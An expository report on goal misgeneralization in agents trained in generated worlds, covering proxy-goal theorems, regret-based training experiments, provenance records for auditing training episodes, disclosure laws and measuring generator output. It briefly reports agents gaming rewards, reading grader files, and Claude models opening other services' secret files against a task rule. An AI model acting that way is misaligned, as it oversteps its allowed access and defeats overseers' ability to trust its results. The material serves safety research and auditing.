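In some worlds, every way of acting that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training there cannot penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy instead. A distinguishing world is one where some way of acting that is best for the proxy scores more than a margin *C* below the best possible score on the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing worlds in training and β their share in deployment, where the agent is used. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

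Ordinary training pushes up the average reward over a fixed distribution of worlds and stops somewhat short of perfection, say within ε of the best possible average. The first theorem covers this case. If α ≤ ε, there is an agent π that pursues the proxy as well as possible in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

$$V^R(\pi;D_{\text{train}})\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';D_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

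$$V^R(\pi;D_{\text{deploy}})\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';D_{\text{deploy}})-\beta C$$

An agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained and then do badly in deployment. The agent constructed in the proof pursues the proxy everywhere. In training, it loses nothing in the ordinary worlds and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of the worlds.

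Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of them, so α is 1%. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 1 in each of the remaining mazes, or 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can leave this behavior uncorrected. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999, so a mouse that took ten unnecessary steps in every maze would lose about as much as one that ignored the cheese in 1% of them. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes in deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average score falls by more than 0.72.

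The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but it does not imply that training will produce one. Whether training does so depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

The second theorem concerns a different way of training, which looks for the agent whose worst regret in any world is as small as possible. This objective is called minimax regret. Any agent that comes within ε of the optimum satisfies

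$$V^R(\pi;D)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';D)-\varepsilon$$

for every distribution *D* over the same set of worlds, including the one in deployment. The reasoning is short. An agent that can tell which world it is in could act perfectly in each, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every world, and an average can't exceed the maximum. For the mouse, imagine an opponent who picks the mazes. As long as the mouse runs to the corner, the opponent keeps moving the cheese, and the mouse can bring its worst regret down only by going to the cheese.

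The guarantee covers only worlds in the set. If every bay the generator can produce has a lamp, a robot that chases lamps satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also weakens when the agent sees only part of its world, as any agent with a camera does. Suppose a box is behind one of two identical doors. No robot can choose correctly in both cases, so some regret is unavoidable, and the objective doesn't reward the robot for reducing smaller regrets elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version with an extra term to account for this and note that a large term undermines the guarantee.

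### A mouse in three grid worlds

The same team tested the theory in three grid worlds, each 13 by 13 squares. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and tested the trained mice in worlds that were mostly distinguishing. One group of mice trained on randomly sampled worlds. The others trained on a list of 4,096 worlds, continually updated to keep those with the highest estimated regret. In one version of this regret-based selection, PLR⊥, the list could contain only randomly sampled worlds. In another, ACCEL, the program also made altered copies, for example by moving walls. In the main experiments, these alterations never turned an ordinary world into a distinguishing one.

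Regret depends on the best possible score, which a developer normally doesn't know. The team estimated it using the highest score the mouse had reached in that world. They also computed it exactly with a search algorithm, which is possible in a small grid but not in a realistic world.

| Grid world | Proxy goal | Random sampling | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top-left corner | Failed below about 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
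| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | Failed below about 1% | Most versions worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | Failed below about 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret; ACCEL did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing worlds the team tried, down to one in 100,000. Mice that did badly in the distinguishing worlds had learned the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary worlds and scored highly on the proxy.

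The problem in Keys and Chests came from the way regret was estimated. In the distinguishing worlds, chests are rare and a mouse seldom gets a high score by luck. The highest recorded score was therefore too low, which made the regret look small, so the worlds the mouse needed were not selected. The problem was worse for ACCEL than for PLR⊥, presumably because ACCEL also filled its list with copies of the wrong worlds. The same problem could occur in any realistic task where success is rare at first.

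The share that a developer needs depends on how conspicuous the proxy is, and nobody knows what the proxy is in an unreviewed world, so the percentages should not be read as safety thresholds. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more tempting by including its position six times in the mouse's input and the cheese's position only once. When they included each position once, even random sampling was fairly robust at small shares. With more copies of the dish's position, random sampling became much more vulnerable, while regret-based selection held up about as well as before.

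Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.1%, random sampling gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it level with most of the regret-based methods at 200 million. A few good worlds may not be enough to dislodge a goal that already earns nearly full reward. By contrast, in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to teach a language model a new behavior, however much clean text surrounded them. The two settings differ too much for a direct comparison, though.

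Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on the worlds where the agent scores worst. This requires no estimate of the best possible score, but it failed completely. In Cheese in the Corner, mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese made up around 80% of the selected worlds at most values of α, and the mice did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes. Selecting by regret avoids this problem because nobody could have done better in an impossible maze.

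Even the better methods left blind spots. When the team tested mice in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different places, a mouse could succeed with the cheese in some places and fail with it in others. Regret-based selection also takes more computation. For every batch of episodes a mouse learned from, it played about two more only to estimate regret. This roughly doubled the training time in a fast grid world, and the extra time could be a serious problem in a world model that has to generate every frame.

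### Whether more variety solves the problem

An advocate of generated worlds could argue that they solve this problem, because variety breaks accidental links between features. A simulator with one hand-built warehouse has a lamp in every bay, while a generator can produce thousands of different bays. The experiments partly support this argument. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure in Langosco and colleagues' agents. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also found that more varied training prevented the failure. SIMA 2's progress in natural scenes also suggests that variety helps.

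But the worlds have to vary in a way that separates the goal from the proxy, and the number of worlds doesn't affect whether they do. If a generator puts a lamp over 999 bays out of 1,000, a million warehouses will include about 1,000 bays without lamps, but α is still 0.1%, below the level at which random sampling worked in any of the three grid worlds. Generating ten million warehouses wouldn't change α. Small variations may not be enough either. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, their agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

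A designer who suspects that the lamps are a problem can ask for bays without them, but regularities that nobody thinks of are harder to address. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with diverse training, because someone has to anticipate all the relevant kinds of diversity and some features always stay fixed. Counting which features occur together can reveal some of these regularities. Mixing worlds from unrelated sources should also help, because two generators, or a generator and a human-built game, are less likely to share a regularity. If a fifth of the warehouses come from a source that places lamps at random, α rises to about 10%. No experiment has tested whether mixing helps, and it would help little if both generators had learned from the same footage.

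Regret-based selection is attractive because no one has to name the proxy. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, it assumes that the agent can train in worlds that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward in those worlds is correct.

For worlds written as code, the first assumption is often realistic. One variant of ACCEL could also move the cheese anywhere in the maze, which prevented the failure even when random sampling never produced a distinguishing world. This worked because someone had made the cheese's position editable. In a generated program, an automatic editor could move or delete every object in turn without being told which one matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also list world models as a place where an agent could train in distinguishing situations, but they did not test any. A developer using a world model depends on prompts and on the model's ability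 to render a combination that is rare in its training data.

The second assumption is less likely to hold when an AI model judges the episodes. If the judge has also learned that loading bays have lamps, it may mark a correct delivery to an unlit bay as a failure. Every attempt in that world then gets a low score, including the best on record, so the estimated regret is close to zero. The selection would discard the one warehouse that could have corrected the robot, much as it passed over the useful worlds in Keys and Chests. Developers who use regret-based selection therefore still need to check rewards, especially in unusual worlds.

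A reward may not be necessary in those worlds. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained with an algorithm called ACE generalized correctly. The agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information there. This would relax the second assumption but not the first, since the agent still had to experience the moved coins.

None of these results comes from a neural generator, and no published study appears to have tested for goal misgeneralization in agents trained in neurally generated worlds. In the closest study, *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained agents entirely inside world models of seven games, including CoinRun. They trained each world model on a million recorded steps from 200 levels of its game. The agents then practiced in episodes of 5 to 22 steps generated by the model, starting more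 often from points where they had recently done better than expected. On unseen levels of the real CoinRun, they averaged 6.20 points, compared with 5.36 for agents with randomly chosen starting points and 5.31 for the best method without a world model.

This is good evidence that agents can learn transferable skills in generated worlds, and that choosing the worlds well makes a difference. It doesn't show what the agents were pursuing. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, in both the recorded and the unseen levels, so an agent that simply runs right would score as well as one that seeks the coin. Güzel and colleagues needed about four days on a single graphics card to train each agent, and the code for levels with moved coins is public. Testing the agents on those levels would be an easy first step.

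## Recording which worlds an agent was trained in

Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices because they knew what had earned reward at each stage of training. Developers who train an agent in generated worlds need a provenance record to know the same about it. This is a stored account of where each world came from and how they used it in training. The record lets someone investigate a problem that nobody suspected during training, though it doesn't make any world safer.

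### What to write down, and when

The simplest method is to pass everything between the agent and the generator through one logging program. Before the first frame, this program numbers the episode and stores the generator's version, the prompt and the other settings. During the episode, it records each action and event, and the number of the frame in which it took effect. Afterwards, it adds the reward and any screening results. The learning program then has to report which episodes it used. In the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, most episodes served only to estimate regret, so a list of every episode would have shown three times as many as the mouse agents learned from.

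| Field | What it helps to find out later |
|---|---|
| Generator version and settings | Which other worlds may share a flaw found in this one |
| Prompt or starting image | Whether a situation is missing because nobody asked for it or because the generator didn't deliver it |
| Random seed | Whether the same inputs produce the same world again |
| Events added during the run, and their source | Whether a surprise came from the generator, a planning model or a person |
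| Agent checkpoint (the saved version of its network) | What the agent could already do, and what it had learned before this episode |
| Actions | Whether the agent caused what happened or the world drifted that way by itself |
| Task, and who or what set it | Whether a bad habit started with a particular kind of instruction |
| Reward, its explanation and the reward model's version | Which episodes need a new score if the judge turns out to be wrong |
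| Screening decisions, with the version of the screen | What the filter removed, and whether it removed some kinds of world far more often |
| Use in an update, with the batch number | Whether the agent learned from the episode at all, and in what order |

Suppose the warehouse robot starts heading for lamps after deployment. An engineer with this record can look through the stored pictures of loading bays and find lamps over nearly all of them. No prompt mentions a lamp, so the generator must have added them. If lamps became common only after the generator's version changed, the engineer knows which batches to examine. The engineer can also count how many bays without lamps the robot learned from. Without the last field, that count could include hundreds of corrective worlds that a filter discarded.

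Nobody appears to have published a record format for worlds that a neural network generates. The closest precedent is a system for hand-written software tasks, described in *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026). The agent works in a sealed container. A separate program, out of the agent's reach, digitally signs each command and network request before it takes effect, so later edits are detectable. After the episode, a verifier with no network connection computes the reward from the signed record alone. If the record is missing or has a gap, the reward is 0.

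In one task, an agent had to replace a leaked password without opening other services' secret files. Three Claude models broke that rule in 11 of 24 episodes. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this, because the new password worked either way. The cause, visible in the record, was a search of the whole code repository for the leaked password. After Ghosh added a paragraph to the instructions restating the rule at that step, the models broke it in 0 of 24 episodes. Ghosh's company licenses further tasks of this kind, so it has a financial interest in the method, but the code and three of the tasks are public.

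A developer using generated worlds could adopt the rule about gaps and refuse to train on any episode with an incomplete record. Recomputing the reward is harder because an AI model judging a video may give different answers for the same record, unlike Ghosh's verifier, so the record should also include the original verdict. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends storing the complete episode and the reason for each part of the reward. When an agent games its reward, its score goes up, so the problem can't be detected from scores alone.

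*Avalon-M1* (2026) used such logs to audit between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions across 147 environments every one to three days. It looked for impossible events, such as a session with two final results; signs of cheating, such as an agent reading the grader's files; and large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer earned some reward. For the three best sessions in each environment, it also rebuilt the agent's work from its edits to check what the agent really did. All of this is possible for worlds written as code, but in a world model, a reviewer would have to watch the video instead of reading the agent's edits.

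### Storing the recipe or the recording

A recipe is everything needed to reproduce an episode: the generator, its settings, the prompt, the seed, the added events and the actions. At 24 frames a second, a one-minute episode contains at most 1,440 actions. With a few bytes per action and a page of text, its recipe is about 10 kilobytes.

This is usually enough to replay a world written as code, as long as the developer also keeps the program and the exact versions of the software it depends on. Exact replay of a world model can fail because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and the order can change with the model of card, the software version or the number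 of sessions running at once.

Such a difference would be invisible in a single frame, but a world model generates each frame from the ones before it, so the difference can grow until a door is in a different place. The recorded actions may then steer the robot into a wall. If the agent chooses new actions instead, it avoids the wall, but this creates a new episode, which is not evidence of what happened in training. Developers can force a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows the computation and still ties the recipe to particular hardware and software.

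The other risk is that the generator disappears. A company that owns its generator can archive the network, but a customer who rents one can't, and may not know when it changes. *LeakBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that build clinical prediction models, logs both the model name requested and the name the provider returned, but does not treat the returned name as proof of a fixed version. A customer could check for changes by running the same few prompts, seeds and actions every week and keeping the video. A sudden difference would suggest that the provider had changed the generator, but the customer still couldn't recover the old version.

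A developer who uses a world model therefore has to store at least some of what the agent saw as well as the recipe.

### What storage costs

At 5 megabits a second, a reasonable rate for high-definition video, one minute takes

$$5\ \text{Mbit/s}\times 60\ \text{s}\div 8\ \text{bits per byte}=37.5\ \text{MB}$$

and a million minutes take 37.5 terabytes, a little over twice what the same footage takes at a gigabyte an hour. A million minutes is a plausible size for a training run. The longest runs in the mouse experiments had 1.5 billion steps, which would be slightly more than that at 24 steps a second.

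If cloud storage costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping all of this video costs around $750 a month. Generating it at Genie 4's public price would cost about $6 million. Storage could still become an obstacle for a run a hundred times larger, or for a developer who has to keep every run for years. In those cases, cheaper kinds of evidence can replace most of the video.

| What to keep | Per minute | Per million minutes | What it allows |
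|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 10 kB | 10 GB | Generating the episode again, if replay works |
| Hash of the video | 32 bytes | 32 MB | Checking that a copy is identical to the original |
| One numerical summary per second | 120 kB | 120 GB | Searching for similar scenes |
| One still picture every five seconds | 600 kB | 600 GB | Seeing most of the objects that appeared |
| Full video | 37.5 MB | 37.5 TB | Watching the episode |

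A hash is a short number computed from a file that changes completely if one bit of the file changes. It can prove that a recording is unaltered, but it can't be used to find recordings that contain lamps. If the developer deletes the video and a replay differs slightly from it, the hashes won't match, and the mismatch doesn't show how large the difference was. The numerical summaries are more like the fingerprints that let LAION search for pictures it no longer had. An image-recognition network produces them, and similar scenes have similar summaries. The sizes in the table assume about a thousand numbers per summary and 50 kilobytes per picture.

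A developer could keep full video for only a random 2% of episodes, and everything else in the table for all of them. This would take about 1.5 terabytes, or 4% of the original. The random sample can miss rare flaws. If a flaw occurs in 250 of a million one-minute episodes, about five of them will be in the sample. If it occurs in 50, the sample will miss it entirely more than a third of the time. *What Broke & Why* also suggests sampling when training produces too much to log, while keeping full logs of evaluations. Random sampling alone would be too little for an audit like *Avalon-M1*'s, which depends on the highest-scoring sessions, so the developer should also keep full records of those sessions and of some episodes that screening rejected.

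The sample also has to be random. If the team picks the recordings after seeing the results, an auditor can't use them to estimate how common anything is. One solution is to select videos by a hash of the episode number, so that nobody can choose which ones to keep.

Hashes can also protect the record as a whole. In a hash chain, each entry *r_i* enters a hash together with the hash of everything before it:

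$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the bars mean concatenation. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. The developer could still recompute the whole chain after an edit, so an outside party should receive the latest hash at regular intervals.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on auditing reinforcement learning, distinguishes three kinds of proof. An intact hash chain shows that nobody edited the record later. Exact replay shows that the recorded steps can be reproduced in the same environment. What the paper calls provenance connects each decision to the rule that produced it. According to the paper, the first two do not establish that the record came from the training it is supposed to describe. A developer could keep a perfect log of a small, well-reviewed run and release an agent from a different one. Guarding against this requires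 hashes of the agent's network before and after each recorded batch, and an auditor who can rerun at least a few of the updates. Rounding also affects these reruns, so the auditor may have to accept a close match.

### What datasheets, Reward Reports and watermarks add

A manager or regulator cannot read a log with a million entries, but people can write documentation that explains it. The best-known format is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several of these questions suit generated worlds well. One is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if so, how anyone checked that it is representative. Another is whether it depends on outside resources that may change, as a recipe depends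 on its generator.

Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. They also don't want the writing automated, because it is meant to make the dataset's creators think. A datasheet therefore can't replace the log of training worlds, but writing one for each generator version and set of prompts would be manageable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would admit no training dataset to a company's registry without a datasheet. Such a rule may achieve little, though. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites studies that found such documents often inconsistent or incomplete, with little incentive for organizations to improve them.

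A datasheet also describes a fixed collection. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is inadequate when a system's own decisions produce its later data, as an agent's do. They propose the Reward Report, a document that designers keep updating to record what the system optimizes, why they chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. For the warehouse, an entry might state that the team expects the reward model to recognize deliveries to unlit bays, and that a check of 200 such deliveries would test this. If the check fails, the team has to explain in the next version what changed. The paper's examples include Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the game-playing system MuZero, and it mainly covers systems already in use. A training run in generated worlds can change faster than anyone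 can update a report, so new versions would have to follow events such as a new generator or reward model. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expresses hope that such reports will eventually support certification, with trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission among the readers.

Versioned libraries of environments preserve the worlds themselves. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its NeMo Gym library announce more than 70 new environments, and the company published the environments and datasets from the training of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. This is far more than most developers disclose, and it shows that a large company can publish this much. Libraries suit worlds that are programs, which can be stored. Even for these, only episode records can show how often an agent trained in each world and what happened to it there.

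Watermarks and content credentials are of limited use for recording which worlds an agent was trained in. A watermark is a hidden signal in a picture or sound that marks it as AI-generated. Content credentials are signed information about a file's origin and edits, which travel with the file but are easily lost when someone converts it. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), EU law has required providers to mark synthetic media in machine-readable form since August 2, 2026, with a deadline of December 2 for systems already on the market. Such a mark can help a developer avoid accidentally training the next generator on generated footage, but it normally doesn't identify the prompt, the seed or the agent. Frames that go straight from a generator to an agent may never become a file that could carry credentials. A watermark in every training frame would also add a pattern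 that is absent from the real world, and whether an agent could learn to notice it seems to be untested.

### What the law requires

Two laws require developers to publish information about training data. Both were written mainly with human-made text and media in mind, and neither mentions training environments.

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Its section on synthetic data applies when a provider trains a model directly on the outputs of another AI model, such as AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The provider must state the type of data, name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and give some information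 about other models used.

A reward model's outputs clearly belong in that section. Video from a world model probably does too, since the agent learns directly from another AI system's output. Worlds written as code are a harder case, because the agent learns from what the program does when it runs and may never see the language model's text. The agent's own actions are not another model's output, but the notice also covers input that a model receives in use if the model actively learns from it, which suggests a broad view of training data. This is an interpretation of the text, and the Commission does not appear to have ruled on generated experience.

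Even on the broadest reading of the template, a provider could tick "video" and name Genie 3 without disclosing the prompts, rewards or number of worlds. Providers may also leave dynamic datasets out of their size estimates. The template applies only to general-purpose models on the EU market, so an agent that stays in the laboratory needs no summary.

Two published training summaries do not show whether the models they describe trained in any generated world. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialized models as sources of synthetic data, but does not mention environments or episodes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" and names no model that generated synthetic data.

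The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gives OpenAI's a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's a C, and both a D+ for usefulness. The lab found 80 summaries and published a preliminary list of 46 models whose mandatory summary it could not find, including Google's video generator Veo 3.1 and several Gemini Robotics models. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

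California's AB 2013 is narrower and may not cover some agents. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), covers publicly available systems that can generate content such as text, images, video or audio. An agent built on a language model would normally qualify, but one that only outputs motor commands might not. Developers must publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, the last of which is whether they used synthetic data generation. The law defines this as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A world model's video fits this definition if its training footage counts as seed data, but a program that a language model writes from a one-line request fits less well. In either case, answering "yes" seems to be enough, because developers can choose whether to explain why they used synthetic data.

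OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions synthetic data in one sentence of its opening paragraph: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets. A court could still weaken the California law that requires these summaries. xAI argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets, while California regards the summaries as factual information about a product. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that a federal appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Companies must still publish the summaries in the meantime.

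A developer could therefore comply fully with both laws without keeping a record of which worlds its agent trained in. For now, the reason to keep one is that the developer may need it.

### Signs that a record cannot support an audit

Gaps in a record often go unnoticed until someone tries to use it. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) kept logs, settings and saved checkpoints for its largest model, but still had to reconstruct some details of which examples the model had trained on, and could not recover the exact launch command. When *LeakBench* ran its current audit on files from August 2026, one file lacked the necessary fields. Both teams reported these problems, and a less careful team would probably have more of them.

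An auditor should be suspicious of a record with any of these features:

- The number of episodes doesn't match the number of updates multiplied by the batch size.
- There are no crashed sessions, rejected worlds or failed calls to the reward model. In a large run these always occur, so someone has removed them or the system never logged them.
- The generator field contains a product name, such as "Genie 4", with no date, settings or control worlds.
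- Rewards are bare numbers, and nobody can say which version of the reward model produced them.
- The prompts are there but the events and plans that other AI systems added during the session are not.
- The agent, or a program it can modify, writes the log.
- All the stored videos show successful episodes.

The most direct test of a team's training records takes an afternoon. An auditor picks a batch at random from the middle of training and asks the team to list its episodes, show what the agent saw in one of them, and explain the reward the agent received in that episode.

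## Measuring what a world generator produces

A complete training record lets an engineer open any one episode, but nobody can watch a million of them. To learn what the worlds had in common, a team has to estimate the distribution of worlds from a sample.

### Choosing features and drawing a sample

The team starts with a list of features to count. For the warehouse robot, it might include the position of the loading bay, whatever marks it, the lighting, and what any people present are doing. The reward belongs on the list too, because a feature that correlates with reward can become a proxy goal. The list covers only what someone has thought of, so a sensible precaution is to have a vision model describe a few hundred episodes in free text and then count everything it mentions, including objects that seem irrelevant.

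A feature list can also steer the generator from the start. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* for scenarios that test the safety of language-model agents. They divided the possible failures into 16 kinds and wrote seven full scenarios for each. A language model then produced 100 more per kind. An automatic selection kept 60 of each 100, covering the main ways of failing while limiting how many scenarios shared a line of business or the same tools, and people inspected a sample. This gave 67 scenarios of each kind. However, covering a list evenly doesn't guarantee that the scenarios cover features missing from it.

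The sample has to come from the worlds the agent trained on, in the same proportions. If the record contains batch numbers, the team can draw episodes at random from batches across the whole run. Without recordings, the team has to generate new worlds with the same generator version, settings and mix of prompts. Demonstration videos are unsuitable because someone chose them for their appearance.

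### Following the agent's own path

A world model generates only what the agent's actions bring into view. If a tester walks through newly generated warehouses, the videos show what a curious person would find, and the robot may never have gone near most of it. The right sample is therefore the agent's own episodes. If those are no longer available, the next best sample is new episodes in which a saved version of the agent, from the same stage of training, chooses the actions.

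The agent's habits can greatly change the result. Suppose every warehouse has two bays, and each bay independently has a 50% chance of containing a lit lamp. A robot that picks a bay at random ends up at a lit bay in 50% of episodes. A robot that has begun to follow lamps ends up at one in 75%, because it fails only when both bays are dark. The generator is the same, but the second robot gets more practice with lamps and less without them, which could strengthen the habit. A team that measured the generator only with the random robot would report 50% and miss this effect. This argument is based on how world models work, not on an experiment.

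The labels also need a third option, "bay not seen", besides "lamp" and "no lamp". Otherwise, every episode in which the robot never saw the bay will count as an unlit bay.

Even when a world is written as code and designers can find every lamp by searching its program files, they have to look at the episodes to learn how often the agent reached one.

### Labeling the episodes and checking the labels

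In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used automatic labeling to measure whom video generators show when the prompt asks only for "a person" doing something. They wrote prompts for 42 everyday activities, such as baking cookies, and generated ten videos per prompt with different random seeds. Three vision-language models then labeled the apparent gender and ethnicity of the main character in 16 frames per video, and the team took the majority label. They used three models because single models' labels were unstable and sometimes included attributes that weren't in the video. Using fewer frames also made the labels less stable.

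Three people checked 400 of the videos. The models' labels matched the human majority in 99% of cases for gender but only 83% for ethnicity. The checked videos were far more ethnically varied than those from neutral prompts, so the check gives only a rough idea of how often the models mislabel videos from neutral prompts.

Small labeling errors matter most when the feature is rare. Suppose a vision model recognizes 95% of unlit bays and 97% of lit ones. In 10,000 episodes with 100 unlit bays, it finds 95 of those and wrongly adds 297 lit ones, for a total of 392. The team would believe that 3.9% of the bays were unlit when the true share is 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) deals with the same problem in language models that grade answers. The remedy is to have people label some of the same cases, and to estimate from these how often the model recognizes a positive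 case (its sensitivity, *q*₁) and a negative one (its specificity, *q*₀). The standard correction of the raw share *p̂* is then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1), which is 1%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the team had estimated it at 96% instead of 97%, the formula would have returned a negative number. For rare features, it is safer to have people review every episode the model flags, here 392 short clips, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases it missed.

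*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it grades. For generated worlds, this means repeating the human check whenever the generator changes, since the labeling model may be worse at recognizing lamps in the new version's style. The paper also recommends stating which sources of randomness a confidence interval covers. An interval that accounts for the number of episodes but not for the few hundred human labels used in the correction will be too narrow.

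### How many worlds to review

A small sample of worlds is enough to show that nearly every bay has a lamp. If 5 of 500 sampled bays are unlit, the estimated share of unlit bays is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. That is precise enough to show that the robot has had little practice without lamps. Watching 500 two-minute episodes takes about 17 hours, so two people could do it in a little over one working day.

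It takes far more to show that something is rare. The chance of missing a flaw with rate *p* in *n* independent samples, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also sets the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample. At 95% confidence, this is the rate for which that chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. If a team reviews 3,000 worlds and finds no case, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 requires reviewing 30,000 worlds. At two minutes each, this would take one full-time reviewer 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks. If the team had no recordings and bought new footage at Genie 4's public price, it would also pay about $360,000. A rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still allow almost 100 cases in a million episodes.

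The rule assumes that the reviewer would have recognized every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a vision model catches only 80% of cases, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the sample needed rises from 30,000 worlds to 37,500. A tired reviewer watching at four times normal speed may do worse, and the team can't tell how much worse without planting known cases in the sample.

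The samples must also be independent. If 30,000 episodes come from 50 prompts and the flaw depends on the prompt, the team has examined only 50 independent cases. The bound is then 3/50, or 6% of prompts, no matter how many episodes each prompt generates.

### Eight varied warehouses with one shared clue

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a set of worlds that looks diverse by most measures. In one invented set of eight episodes, for example, the robot delivers the box only when the bay has a lamp.

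| Floor | Time | Box | Lamp over bay | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Day | Red | Yes | Yes |
| Concrete | Day | Blue | No | No |
| Concrete | Night | Red | No | No |
| Concrete | Night | Blue | Yes | Yes |
| Wood | Day | Red | No | No |
| Wood | Day | Blue | Yes | Yes |
| Wood | Night | Red | Yes | Yes |
| Wood | Night | Blue | No | No |

The problem appears only when someone compares each feature with the reward. The success rate is 100% with a lamp and 0% without, but 50% on either floor, at either time and with either box. Counting single features doesn't reveal this, since half the floors are concrete, half the episodes take place at night, half the boxes are red and half the bays have lamps. A table of which features occur together doesn't reveal it either, since every pair of features is perfectly balanced.

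Researchers often use a single score instead of such tables, the simplest being the average distance between worlds. If the distance between two worlds is the share of features on which they differ, the average over all pairs in this set is 0.57, the highest possible for eight worlds with these features.

The Vendi score is more refined. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the "effective number" of species in a forest is lower if one species dominates. The user picks a function that gives any two items a similarity between 0 and 1. The similarities of all *n* items form a table *K*, and the eigenvalues λ of *K*/*n*, which always sum to 1, describe how the variation spreads over independent directions. The score is

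$$VS=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score equals *n*, the number of items, if the items have nothing in common, and 1 if they are all the same. For the eight warehouses, the score is exactly 4 when the similarity of two warehouses is measured as the share of the four world features on which they match.

That calculation leaves out the reward. If the team adds it as a fifth feature, the score is 3.9, whereas a reward unconnected with the other features would give 4.5. The average distance stays at 0.57 in both cases. Friedman and Dieng claim this advantage for their score over average distances, which ignore correlations between features. But a drop from 4.5 to 3.9 doesn't identify the lamp as the cause, and a team that had only the 3.9 wouldn't know the score had dropped.

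When worlds vary in many features, losing the variation in one barely lowers the Vendi score. A set that varies evenly and independently in 100 features has a score of 20. Putting a lamp over every bay, so that one feature no longer varies, lowers it to 19.4. In practice, generated worlds differ in far more than 100 ways, and a team has no ideal set to compare them with.

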